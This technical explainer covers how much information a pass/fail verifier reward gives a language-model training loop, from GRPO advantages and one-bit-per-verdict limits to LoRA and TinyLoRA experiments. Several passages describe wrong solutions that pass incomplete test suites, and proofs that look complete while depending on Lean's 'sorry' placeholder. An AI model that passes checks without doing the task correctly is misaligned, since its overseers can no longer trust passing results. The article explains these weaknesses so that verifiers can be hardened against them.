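# How much information a pass/fail verifier reward supplies to a training loop

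## How a pass/fail check enters training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gains most of its ability in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text. Developers then train it further. In much of this further training on tasks that a computer can check, especially mathematics and programming, the model attempts a problem, and a program called a verifier checks the attempt and returns a verdict of pass or fail.

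Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it does more of whatever earned a high reward, and in RLVR the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, an introduction to the algorithms, notes that the two methods differ mainly in where the reward comes from.

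### One problem through the loop

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating checkable problems in bulk, describes the training loop in its usual order. The training program draws a problem, the model generates several candidate solutions, and the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each. The program then updates the model's parameters to make the solutions that passed more likely and the ones that failed less likely. The loop then repeats with another problem and the updated model.

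For example, a small programming exercise might be to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The verifier runs the function on three lists and compares the results with stored answers. The function should return 2 for [3, 1, 2], 4 for [7, 7, 4], and −5 for [−5, −2, −9]. An attempt passes only if all three results match.

The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed.

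- One attempt sorts the list and takes the last entry but one. It returns 7 for the second list and fails.
- Another walks through the list keeping the two largest distinct numbers so far, both set to 0 at the start. It gets the first two lists right, returns 0 for the third, and fails. Its verdict is the same as that of a program that does not run at all.
- A third removes duplicates, sorts, and takes the last entry but one. This is correct for any list with at least two distinct numbers, and it passes.
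- A fourth also keeps two running numbers but starts them at −1000. It passes all three tests, although it is wrong: given −2000 and −1500, it returns −1000.

Suppose the other four fail for one slip or another. The loop now has two passes and six fails to work with.

The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a problem. An episode is one complete attempt, from prompt to verdict. The pass rate, written *p*, is the probability that the current policy's attempt at a given problem passes. It has to be estimated from attempts (two passes in eight give an estimate of 0.25), and it shifts as training changes the policy.

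*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a real run with the same structure. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or 512 episodes. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. The developers skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions, yet the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward also included an equally weighted component for following the prescribed format, so it held slightly more than a verdict on correctness.

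### What each kind of verifier checks

A test suite, like the one in the exercise, runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so the code can use any method. The suite does not check other inputs, which is why the attempt with −1000 passed. It also misses any quality that the tests do not measure, so the three tests above would pass a function that scrambles the caller's list or takes an hour on a long list.

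An answer checker tests whether a model's final answer equals a stored one. DeepSeek-AI had its model put answers to mathematics problems in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find them. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that extracts the answer, normalises it and tests it for equivalence using text rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. A checker that only compares characters will reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2, even though they are the same number. A larger limitation is that the checker ignores the reasoning, so a derivation with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same verdict as a sound one. The checker also doesn't test whether the stored answer is correct.

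Lean is a proof assistant and programming language in which a person or a model can state a theorem and write a proof for the computer to check. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if the proof establishes the formal statement from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in use. This is a far stronger check than a test suite, since a proof can cover all lists rather than only the ones tested. But the kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates that question from whether the theorem has a valid proof. If someone translates a competition problem into Lean and accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, a valid proof may be easy to find but would not solve the original problem.

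Checking a machine-written proof takes some care. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside code written to mislead, and advises stricter checks for them. For example, the editor can show a theorem as proved even though an earlier result it depends on contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Printing the list of axioms behind the theorem exposes the gap. The strictest procedure builds the submitted proof in a sealed environment and compares the theorem it proves with a trusted copy of the statement. A training loop needs similar precautions because it reinforces whatever passes the check.

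### From verdicts to an update

A verdict is one number, and the model has billions of parameters to adjust. The policy gradient connects the two. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to a product of two factors, which for a whole response reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ is the parameters, *x* is the problem, *y* is the response, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy assigns to that response. The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the response more likely. The training program computes it from the model and the response, without using the verdict. The verdict affects the update through the score, Ψ. A positive score makes the response more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

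The raw reward could serve as the score, but then a fail, which scores 0, would never make a response less likely, and the update would vary widely depending on which responses were sampled. Practical methods therefore subtract a baseline, usually some average of the rewards. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the gradient's variance without changing its expected value. The advantage is the reward minus the expected reward, so it measures how much better an attempt did than the policy's average attempt at that problem. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) uses this definition. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the pass rate *p*, so a pass has an advantage of 1 − *p* and a fail has an advantage of −*p*.

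That leaves the problem of estimating *p*. PPO, the earlier standard algorithm, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), another paper from DeepSeek, dropped that network and used the average of a group of attempts. The result is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples *G* responses to the same problem and gives the *i*-th response, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the advantage

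$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. In the exercise *G* is 8 and the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Had only one attempt passed, it would have received 2.65 and each of the seven fails −0.38, so a rarer success gets a stronger push.

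If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The group then contributes no gradient, and the computing time spent on it is wasted. Gupta and Joshi report that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out. The full GRPO objective also limits how much credit one update can gain by changing a response's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

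GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the exercise, the attempt that starts its running numbers at −1000 gets +1.73 on the tokens that set that bad value, the same as on its working loop. The attempt that failed only on negative numbers gets −0.58 on all its code, most of which is correct. Repeated sampling corrects much of this misplaced credit and blame. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how features of a response that go along with reward build up over many samples, while features unrelated to reward cancel. No amount of sampling would correct the −1000, though, because none of the three tests penalises it.

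Suk and Duan write the policy gradient for one problem as *p*(1 − *p*)(*g*⁺ − *g*⁻), where *p* is the probability that a response passes. The term *g*⁺ is the direction that makes a response more likely, averaged over the responses that pass, and *g*⁻ is the same average over the responses that fail. The verifier sorts the policy's own responses into passes and failures, and the update moves the policy away from the failures and towards the passes.

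### How supervised fine-tuning differs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict every token of given example texts. For the exercise, someone would supply a correct function, and training would raise the probability of each of its tokens. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as one formula. For each token, the formula takes the direction that makes the token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient, then adds up the results. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in GRPO it depends on the advantage, so it can be large, small or negative.

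The texts also have different origins, which matters more for counting information. An example text comes from outside and can contain tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The sky is". One supervised step supplies the word "blue" and strengthens whatever would have led to it. In reinforcement learning, an untrained model samples "halcyon" and fails, samples "serendipity" and fails again, and may need on the order of 100,000 guesses, roughly one for each token in the vocabulary.

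In GRPO, the policy writes the responses it is trained on. Morris and colleagues argue that all the information useful for improving at the task is in the rewards, and that the responses alone contain none, however long they are. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens in an episode, whereas a policy gradient provides a roughly constant amount per episode.

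However, much of the information in supervised fine-tuning data may be useless for the task. A correct function for the exercise includes variable names, spacing and perhaps a comment. Training doesn't separate these incidental details from the part that makes the function correct, so the model has to learn both.

### Why the amount is in dispute

In the exercise, the policy wrote eight programs, and the training program worked out from them how to make each one more or less likely. The verifier contributed eight digits, each a one or a zero. Information theory can be used to calculate exactly how much those digits add to what the model already had. Its unit is the bit, the information gained from learning the outcome of a fair coin toss, and a single pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit. How that information affects the model depends on what training does with it.

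How much information a pass/fail reward supplies became disputed in October 2025, when Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pre-training. A reasoning model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one pass/fail verdict, which carries at most one bit, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimated that pre-training supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its course. Models trained on verdicts had still improved sharply at mathematics and programming, and Ord acknowledged that some bits are far more useful than others.

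Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, accepts that a verifier supplies few bits but argues that all of them concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting the next token has little to do with that task.

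## Why one verdict carries at most one bit

The limit on a verdict follows from three quantities in information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Surprise measures how unexpected an outcome is. An outcome with probability *P* has a surprise of −log₂ *P* bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of one bit, and an event with one chance in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits, the same as ten heads in a row. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprise of zero. Using the logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add up.

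Entropy is the average surprise of an uncertain quantity, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a yes/no outcome with probability *p* it is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which peaks at one bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A bit is therefore different from a binary digit. Every verdict takes one binary digit to store, but a verdict that was easy to predict carries almost no information.

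Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity lowers the entropy of another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

Here *H*(*A* | *B*) is the entropy that *A* still has, on average, for someone who knows *B*. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reveals only whether the number is even. The entropy of the number drops from log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the announcement gives one bit about the number. The calculation gives the same result in the other direction, because "even or odd" has an entropy of one bit and knowing the number removes all of it. This symmetry is useful for verdicts because the entropy of a verdict is much easier to calculate than the entropy of whatever the verifier checks against.

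### The derivation

The unknown quantity in RLVR, written *S*, is the standard that the verifier applies, such as the stored answer in an answer checker or the inputs and expected outputs in a test suite. The learner is the policy together with the program that updates it. The derivation assumes that the learner makes full use of everything it observes. Real training extracts less information, so the result is an upper bound.

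Just before the verdict *r* arrives, the learner has the problem *x*, the response *y* and the history *h*, which contains every earlier problem, response and verdict. The verdict then reveals this much about the standard:

$$I(S; r \mid x, y, h) = H(r \mid x, y, h) - H(r \mid S, x, y, h) \;\le\; H(r \mid x, y, h) \;\le\; H(r) \;\le\; 1$$

The subtracted term, *H*(*r* | *S*, *x*, *y*, *h*), is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the learner also knew the standard. It is zero for a verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same response, so the information in that verdict equals the learner's uncertainty before seeing it. If the verifier errs at random, some uncertainty remains and the verdict carries less information. Extra knowledge cannot raise entropy on average, so the information is also at most *H*(*r*), which cannot exceed one bit because *r* has only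 two possible values.

The result does not depend on the length of the response, because even 50,000 tokens written by the policy contain no information about the standard beyond what was already in the history.

Thinking Machines extend the argument to the parameter update. In a policy gradient, only the advantage depends on the standard. By the data processing inequality, no computation on data can increase the information it carries about something else, so the update carries no more information about the standard than the advantage does. With a fixed baseline, a given response has only two possible updates, one for a pass and one for a fail. The update therefore carries at most one bit about the standard, even though it changes billions of parameters.

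For a series of attempts, the chain rule of information theory splits the total into one term per verdict. With *x* now standing for all the problems and *h<sub>i</sub>* for the history before attempt *i*,

$$I(S; y_1, r_1, \ldots, y_n, r_n \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(S; r_i \mid x, y_i, h_i) \;\le\; n$$

Each term already takes the history into account, so the limit of *n* bits for *n* verdicts holds even when later attempts depend on earlier ones. A learner that chooses its attempts well can get closer to one bit per verdict but cannot average more than that. The limit covers only the verdicts, so an error message from a failed program would be a separate observation with its own entropy.

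### What the pass rate does to the yield

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information on average, and most verdicts carry less. The table shows the average in bits for four pass rates.

| Pass rate *p* | Surprise of a pass | Surprise of a fail | Average, *H*(*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

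A single pass can carry far more than one bit. At a pass rate of 0.001, a pass carries almost 10 bits, but it occurs only about once in 1,000 attempts, and the roughly 999 fails together carry only 1.4 bits. A thousand attempts therefore yield about 11 bits, compared with 1,000 bits at a pass rate of 0.5. The column of averages also applies to the corresponding high pass rates, since a fail at *p* = 0.999 is as rare as a pass at *p* = 0.001.

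*H*(*p*) is itself only an upper bound, because it treats all the policy's responses alike. In the programming exercise, two of eight attempts passed. If the true pass rate is 0.25, *H*(*p*) is 0.811 bits. But suppose half of the attempts have a missing bracket that the learner can spot, and the others pass half the time, so the overall pass rate is still 0.25. The learner already knows that the broken programs will fail, so the verdicts on them carry no information. The verdicts on the others carry one bit each, which makes the average 0.5 bits. A learner that could recognise every correct program would get no information from the verdicts, whatever its pass rate.

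The table also assumes that the pass rate is known. A policy that always gives the same response to a problem has a pass rate of either 0 or 1, so *H*(*p*) is zero. But if the learner has no prior information about which it is, the first verdict can carry a full bit, which is still the maximum.

### A guessing game

Suppose a problem has 1,024 possible answers that the learner considers equally likely. A label gives the correct answer and so supplies log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the learner instead guesses and is told only "right" or "wrong", the first guess has a pass rate of 1/1,024 and its verdict carries 0.011 bits. A "wrong" eliminates only one candidate, leaving 1,023.

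A learner that never repeats a guess needs about 512 tries on average. Each verdict becomes more informative as the learner rules out candidates. With 100 left, a verdict carries 0.081 bits, with 10 left it carries 0.469, and with two left it carries a full bit. In total, the verdicts supply exactly the 10 bits the label would have supplied, or about 0.02 bits per try on average. A learner that forgot its wrong guesses would need 1,024 tries on average.

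If the one-bit limit were the only constraint, the learner could search much faster, finding the right answer among 1,024 candidates with ten yes/no questions that each split the remaining candidates in half, such as "is the answer above 512?". But a verifier only checks complete answers, so the learner has to submit candidates one at a time, and almost every verdict is a predictable "wrong". When an answer does pass, the learner can use it as is.

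*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a small experiment in which simple neural networks had to memorise one value out of 10, 100 or 500. Networks trained on the label needed two episodes at every size, while those trained on a right/wrong reward needed 19, 129 and 599. The right/wrong counts are worse than the 10, 100 and 500 tries that random guessing with no memory would average, although the paper fits them with a power law and interprets its exponent of 0.89, which is below 1, as a sign that the networks did slightly better than random search. The results do support the main prediction that the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible answers with right/wrong feedback but stays flat with labels.

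*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that if an answer is *k* bits long and every answer is equally likely, a learner needs 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 checks in the worst case to be certain of it, which is 1,023 for 10 bits. A learner that stops after *n* checks can succeed only if the right answer is among the *n* it tried or is its one final guess. For a 10-bit answer, its chance of success after 100 checks is therefore at most 101 in 1,024, or about 10%.

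Yueksel shows that each well-chosen bit of outside information about the answer halves the number of checks needed. With a 7-bit hint, only eight of the 1,024 answers remain, and seven checks always suffice. A pre-trained language model starts with something like a hint, because its earlier training makes a few answers far more likely than the rest. Pass/fail training on hard problems depends on this prior knowledge, because a model that spread its guesses evenly over all possible proofs or programs would almost never pass.

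### The second ceiling: the answer key

The number of verdicts is one limit on the total. The content of the answer key is another, because no series of observations can reveal more about the standard than there is to know:

$$I(S; y_1, r_1, \ldots, y_n, r_n \mid x) \;\le\; H(S \mid x)$$

If a problem's answer is an integer from 0 to 999, as in the AIME competition, the answer key holds at most log₂ 1,000, or just under 10, bits for that problem. Training on the problem for a million episodes cannot supply more. A thousand such problems can supply fewer than 10,000 bits in total, however long training continues.

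The figure is lower still if the model already assigns some answers a higher probability than others. A learner that gives one answer a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 has about 6 bits left to learn. The remaining entropy shrinks as the learner becomes more confident, and once it is certain of the answer, further verdicts on that problem give it no more information about the key. They can still change the policy, which may not produce the correct answer every time.

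On average, a label carries at least as much information as a verdict, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the verdict on any guess. The two carry the same amount only in special cases, such as a problem with two possible answers, where a verdict of "wrong" also identifies the right answer.

A test suite has a ceiling of this kind too, set by its inputs and expected outputs. It is usually much higher than 10 bits.

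### Groups of attempts

Sources give either log₂(*K* + 1) bits or *K*·*H*(*p*) bits as the limit on how much information the verdicts on a GRPO group of *K* attempts can carry. For eight attempts at a pass rate of *p* = 0.25, these limits are 3.2 and 6.5 bits.

The smaller figure limits the information in the count of passes, and the larger figure applies to the full list of which attempts passed. Eight attempts can produce zero to eight passes, so the count has nine possible values and an entropy of at most log₂ 9 bits. At a pass rate of 0.25, its entropy is 2.3 bits. The full list can carry more information because, for example, two passes among eight attempts can fall in 28 different ways, all with the same count.

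GRPO uses the list of verdicts, because each response gets its own reward, as *F-GRPO* (2026) describes. The sign of each advantage shows whether that response passed, unless every response in the group passed or every response failed. The advantages don't distinguish those two cases, because they are all zero in both.

With GRPO's scaling, a response in a group of eight can receive any of 15 different advantages, depending on its own verdict and how many of the others passed. For example, an advantage of 1.73 occurs only when the response and exactly one other passed. The entropy of a single advantage can therefore exceed one bit. The excess comes from the verdicts on the other seven responses, so the group still carries at most eight bits.

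But log₂(*K* + 1) also limits the information in the list of verdicts when a problem has a single right answer. The learner can see each response's final answer and knows that attempts with the same answer will get the same verdict. If sixteen attempts end in five different numbers, either one of those numbers is right or none is. That leaves six possible lists, with an entropy of at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. Even sixteen different answers allow only 17 lists, or at most 4.1 bits. Many different programs or proofs can be correct, so the total information for those tasks can come much closer to *K*·*H*(*p*).

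An update can receive more than log₂ *B* bits from a batch of *B* verdicts, although *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025), a summary of the Thinking Machines article and a post by Yingru Li, gives that as the limit. For example, if a batch contains two attempts at unrelated problems, each with a pass rate of 0.5 and a fixed baseline, the verdicts carry two bits, while log₂ 2 is one. Adding the two gradients preserves both bits, because the responses push the parameters in different directions and the four combinations of verdicts give four different sums. With 512 such attempts, the verdicts could carry 512 bits, while log₂ 512 is nine.

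The log₂ of the batch size also doesn't work as a limit on one episode. It would allow nine bits for a batch of 512, although a verdict can carry at most one, and zero bits for a batch of one. The mistake probably comes from reading *B* as the batch size. In the derivation by Thinking Machines, *B* is the number of bins used to round a single episode's advantage. A pass/fail reward with a fixed baseline needs two bins, so the limit is log₂ 2, or one bit.

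### When the verdict could have been computed

When Lean checks a proof, the theorem is in the problem, the proof is in the response, and the kernel's rules are public. The answer key therefore contains nothing unknown, so the ceiling it sets is zero bits. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know every verdict in advance and learn nothing from it.

Verdicts on ordinary mathematics problems also carry almost no information for a learner that can work out the answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a problem determines its answer, the entropy of the answer given the problem is zero. The learner in the guessing game could gain 10 bits only because it could not work out the answer. A reasoner with unlimited compute could learn from an answer checker only where the stored answers are wrong or which formats the checker rejects.

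Reasoning alone cannot determine which inputs hidden tests contain, because their author chose them. In the programming exercise, the attempt that started its running numbers at −1000 passed. From that verdict, an unlimited reasoner could infer that no test had a second-largest number below −1000. This is information about the tests, but it doesn't help in writing a correct function.

The trouble comes from Shannon's assumption that the observer has unlimited computation, and it affects more than verifiers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without any human games to learn from. Its only inputs were the rules and a learning algorithm, both short, so Shannon's theory appears to imply that the trained network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues regard that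 conclusion as plainly wrong and attribute it to the assumption of unlimited computation. To an observer with limited computation, the same data can look random or structured depending on how much computation is available.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already built the limits into the definition. They begin with a family of predictors, written 𝒱, that contains every way of predicting that the observer is able to carry out. The 𝒱-entropy of *B* given *A* is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve when it predicts *B* from *A*:

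$$H_{\mathcal V}(B \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[A](B)\right]$$

Predictive 𝒱-information, or usable information, is the improvement that *A* makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A \to B) = H_{\mathcal V}(B) - H_{\mathcal V}(B \mid A)$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the two quantities can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so in Shannon's sense both carry the same information about the message's topic. But a reader who can't break the code can predict the topic from the plain text and learns practically nothing about it from the encrypted text.

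Applied to a verifier, the definition divides the uncertainty about a verdict into two parts:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(r) = I_{\mathcal V}\big((x,y) \to r\big) + H_{\mathcal V}(r \mid x, y)$$

The 𝒱-information is what the learner can already predict about the verdict from the problem and the response, and the remaining entropy is what the verdict can add. In the example with the missing brackets, the learner gets 0.311 of the 0.811 bits from the programs and the other 0.5 from the verdicts. For Lean, a learner that could run the kernel's checks itself would have no entropy left, but a language model that cannot reliably find the faulty step in a long proof still has plenty. The model is uncertain about the result of a calculation that the kernel carries out.

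The one-bit limit still holds under the new definition. A predictor that ignores the response and gives pass and fail a 50% chance each has an average surprise of exactly one bit, so any family of predictors that includes it has an entropy of at most one bit per verdict.

The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Decrypting a message increases the usable information in it, and Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) more cautiously says that processing adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it matters for how to read a count of bits. The count limits what a learner can find out from the verifier, but not how much better the learner can become at using what was already in the problems and in its own parameters.

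Mao and colleagues tested the extreme case, rewards with zero mutual information with correctness, by training saved copies of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on rewards assigned at random. One copy, saved shortly after the model began a late stage of pre-training on more task-focused text, still improved on synthetic arithmetic problems by an average of 26.8 percentage points from a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs on that copy produced most of the gain. Across twelve copies from that stage, the average change per copy ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. On a copy from just before that stage, random rewards added 4.3 points on average, while genuine verdicts added 79.5.

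## How many bits a whole training run receives

Each verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts in a training run can't supply more bits than the run has episodes. Thinking Machines calculated this limit for two runs. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 competition problems from a collection called MATH. With 32 attempts at each problem, the limit is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The second run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, had 10,400 steps of 512 episodes each, so the limit is 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes.

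Both totals assume a pass rate of one half throughout. The table uses *H*(*p*) bits per verdict instead of one, for a constant pass rate *p*.

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | 320,000 verdicts | 5.3 million verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 320,000 | 5.3 million |
| 0.25 | 0.811 | 260,000 | 4.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 150,000 | 2.5 million |
| 0.03 | 0.194 | 62,000 | 1.0 million |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 26,000 | 430,000 |

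The lower rows are realistic for the start of training. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) logged pass rates over the first 20 steps of GRPO on the harder MATH problems. Llama-3.1-8B passed 3% of the time and Mistral-7B 2%, while Qwen2.5-7B passed 42%. A model that starts at 3% gets more information from each verdict as it improves.

An average pass rate also doesn't show how much problems differ in difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B's average was 42%, for which *H*(*p*) is 0.98 bits, but the model nearly always passed some problems and nearly always failed others. All four attempts got the same verdict in 43% of its groups, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues would expect 14% if every problem were equally hard. Under the distribution of difficulty they fitted to these groups, a learner that knew each problem's pass rate would get about 0.69 bits per verdict. For Llama-3.1-8B,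 90% of the groups had identical verdicts and so gave GRPO no gradient.

The answer key can lower the total further. If each MATH answer took 10 bits to specify, the key to 10,000 problems would hold 100,000 bits, less than a third of the 320,000.

### The comparison with pre-training

Toby Ord's Oxford AIGI essay compares these small totals with the information a model gets per token in pre-training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits once a model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 well into pre-training, when the model can also use the preceding text. Ord uses 3 bits for most of pre-training and checks the figure against GPT-4, which he estimates has 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and was trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, that model has 3 bits of storage for each training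 token.

The check works only if a parameter can hold 30 bits. Thinking Machines cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that capacity, GPT-4 could store 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times Ord's limit of 0.0001 bits per token for reinforcement learning with 10,000-token episodes.

Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord guesses that an AI agent might write a million tokens before receiving a verdict on a software task that takes a person an hour or two, which works out to a millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training supplies 3 bits per token, which is 30,000 times the rate for the 10,000-token episodes and 3 million times the rate for the agent.

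Ord treats a token as requiring the same amount of computation in both kinds of training. This is nearly right if we count only arithmetic operations. Learning from a token takes one forward pass through the model and a backward pass that requires about twice as much computation. Reinforcement learning adds another forward pass to generate the token, which makes roughly four units of work instead of three. The difference in time is larger. Beren points out that a model can process existing text many tokens at once but generates text one token at a time, and during generation the hardware spends much of its time moving data instead of calculating. The gap between the two kinds of training is therefore wider per hour than per token.

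These figures are upper limits, and Ord says that neither kind of training has to reach its limit. His best guess is that reinforcement learning works despite the shortage of information because it teaches narrow tasks in great depth. He expects the shortage to limit its breadth, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as developers scaled up pre-training.

### A test with three million parameters

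If a run supplies so few bits, a small number of trained weights should be enough to store whatever the model learns from them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this testable. It freezes each weight matrix *W* of the original model and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Training changes only *A* and *B*, and γ is constant. The rank is the number of columns in *B*, which is also the number of rows in *A*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trained numbers. A rank-1 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million. At 2 bits per parameter, these could store 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the 320,000-bit ceiling for the MATH run.

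Thinking Machines trained adapters of various ranks with a policy gradient and compared them with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, trying a range of learning rates for each. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as such noisy runs can show. They chose Llama for these runs because the Qwen models' pre-training included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They then used Qwen3-8B-Base in a larger experiment on DeepMath, a harder collection of problems. Adapters of different sizes again improved at almost the same rate as full fine-tuning, including on AIME problems outside the training set.

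In the supervised fine-tuning control, low-rank adapters (LoRA) at first learned as fast as full fine-tuning on two large text datasets, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Adapters small enough to run out of capacity on this text still had enough for what the model learned from pass/fail verdicts. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication, also found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when there is little data, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

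But an adapter with 3 million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits, so the match cannot show whether the model needed 320,000 bits or 300. Telling these apart requires a much smaller adapter.

### A test with thirteen parameters

Ordinary LoRA cannot shrink much further, because even at rank 1 it needs a number for every row and column of each matrix. Morris and colleagues got around this with a design called TinyLoRA, in which the change to each matrix *W* is

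$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top$$

*U*, Σ and *V* come from a standard decomposition of *W* and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The *P<sub>i</sub>* are small random matrices. All of these stay fixed, and training changes only the numbers *v<sub>i</sub>*. Each *v<sub>i</sub>* sets the strength of one fixed, random change to the weights. Many weight matrices can share the same *v<sub>i</sub>*, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

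Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, using GRPO with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three runs. With a 13-parameter adapter, the model scored 91% on GSM8K's test problems.

Each parameter took 16 bits, so the finished adapter held 13 × 16 = 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Training used 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 verdicts, so the adapter could keep at most one bit per 433 verdicts. Even at a constant pass rate of 0.9, the verdicts could have carried 42,000 bits, about 200 times what the adapter could hold.

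So the limit of one bit per verdict did not come close to constraining this result. The adapter is also too small for memorised training answers to explain the higher score. If a GSM8K answer takes about 10 bits, its 208 bits could store only about 20 of the 7,500 answers.

Supervised fine-tuning did worse than GRPO at the same sizes. From a stated baseline of 76%, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while GRPO reached 91% and 95%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the incidental details in the supervised texts.

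Their comparison changes both the feedback and the text, though. The supervised texts came from the dataset, while GRPO trained on the model's own responses. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, kept the model's own responses and changed only the feedback. They trained a teacher model with a larger adapter. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then generated responses, and the teacher provided a training signal for every token, a method called on-policy distillation. On mathematics, the student's rewards were about 10% higher than those of a model with the same kind of adapter trained directly on verdicts. A tiny adapter can evidently handle feedback on every token, so the poor supervised results may be due more to the source of the text the model had to imitate.

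### Two baselines and harder problems

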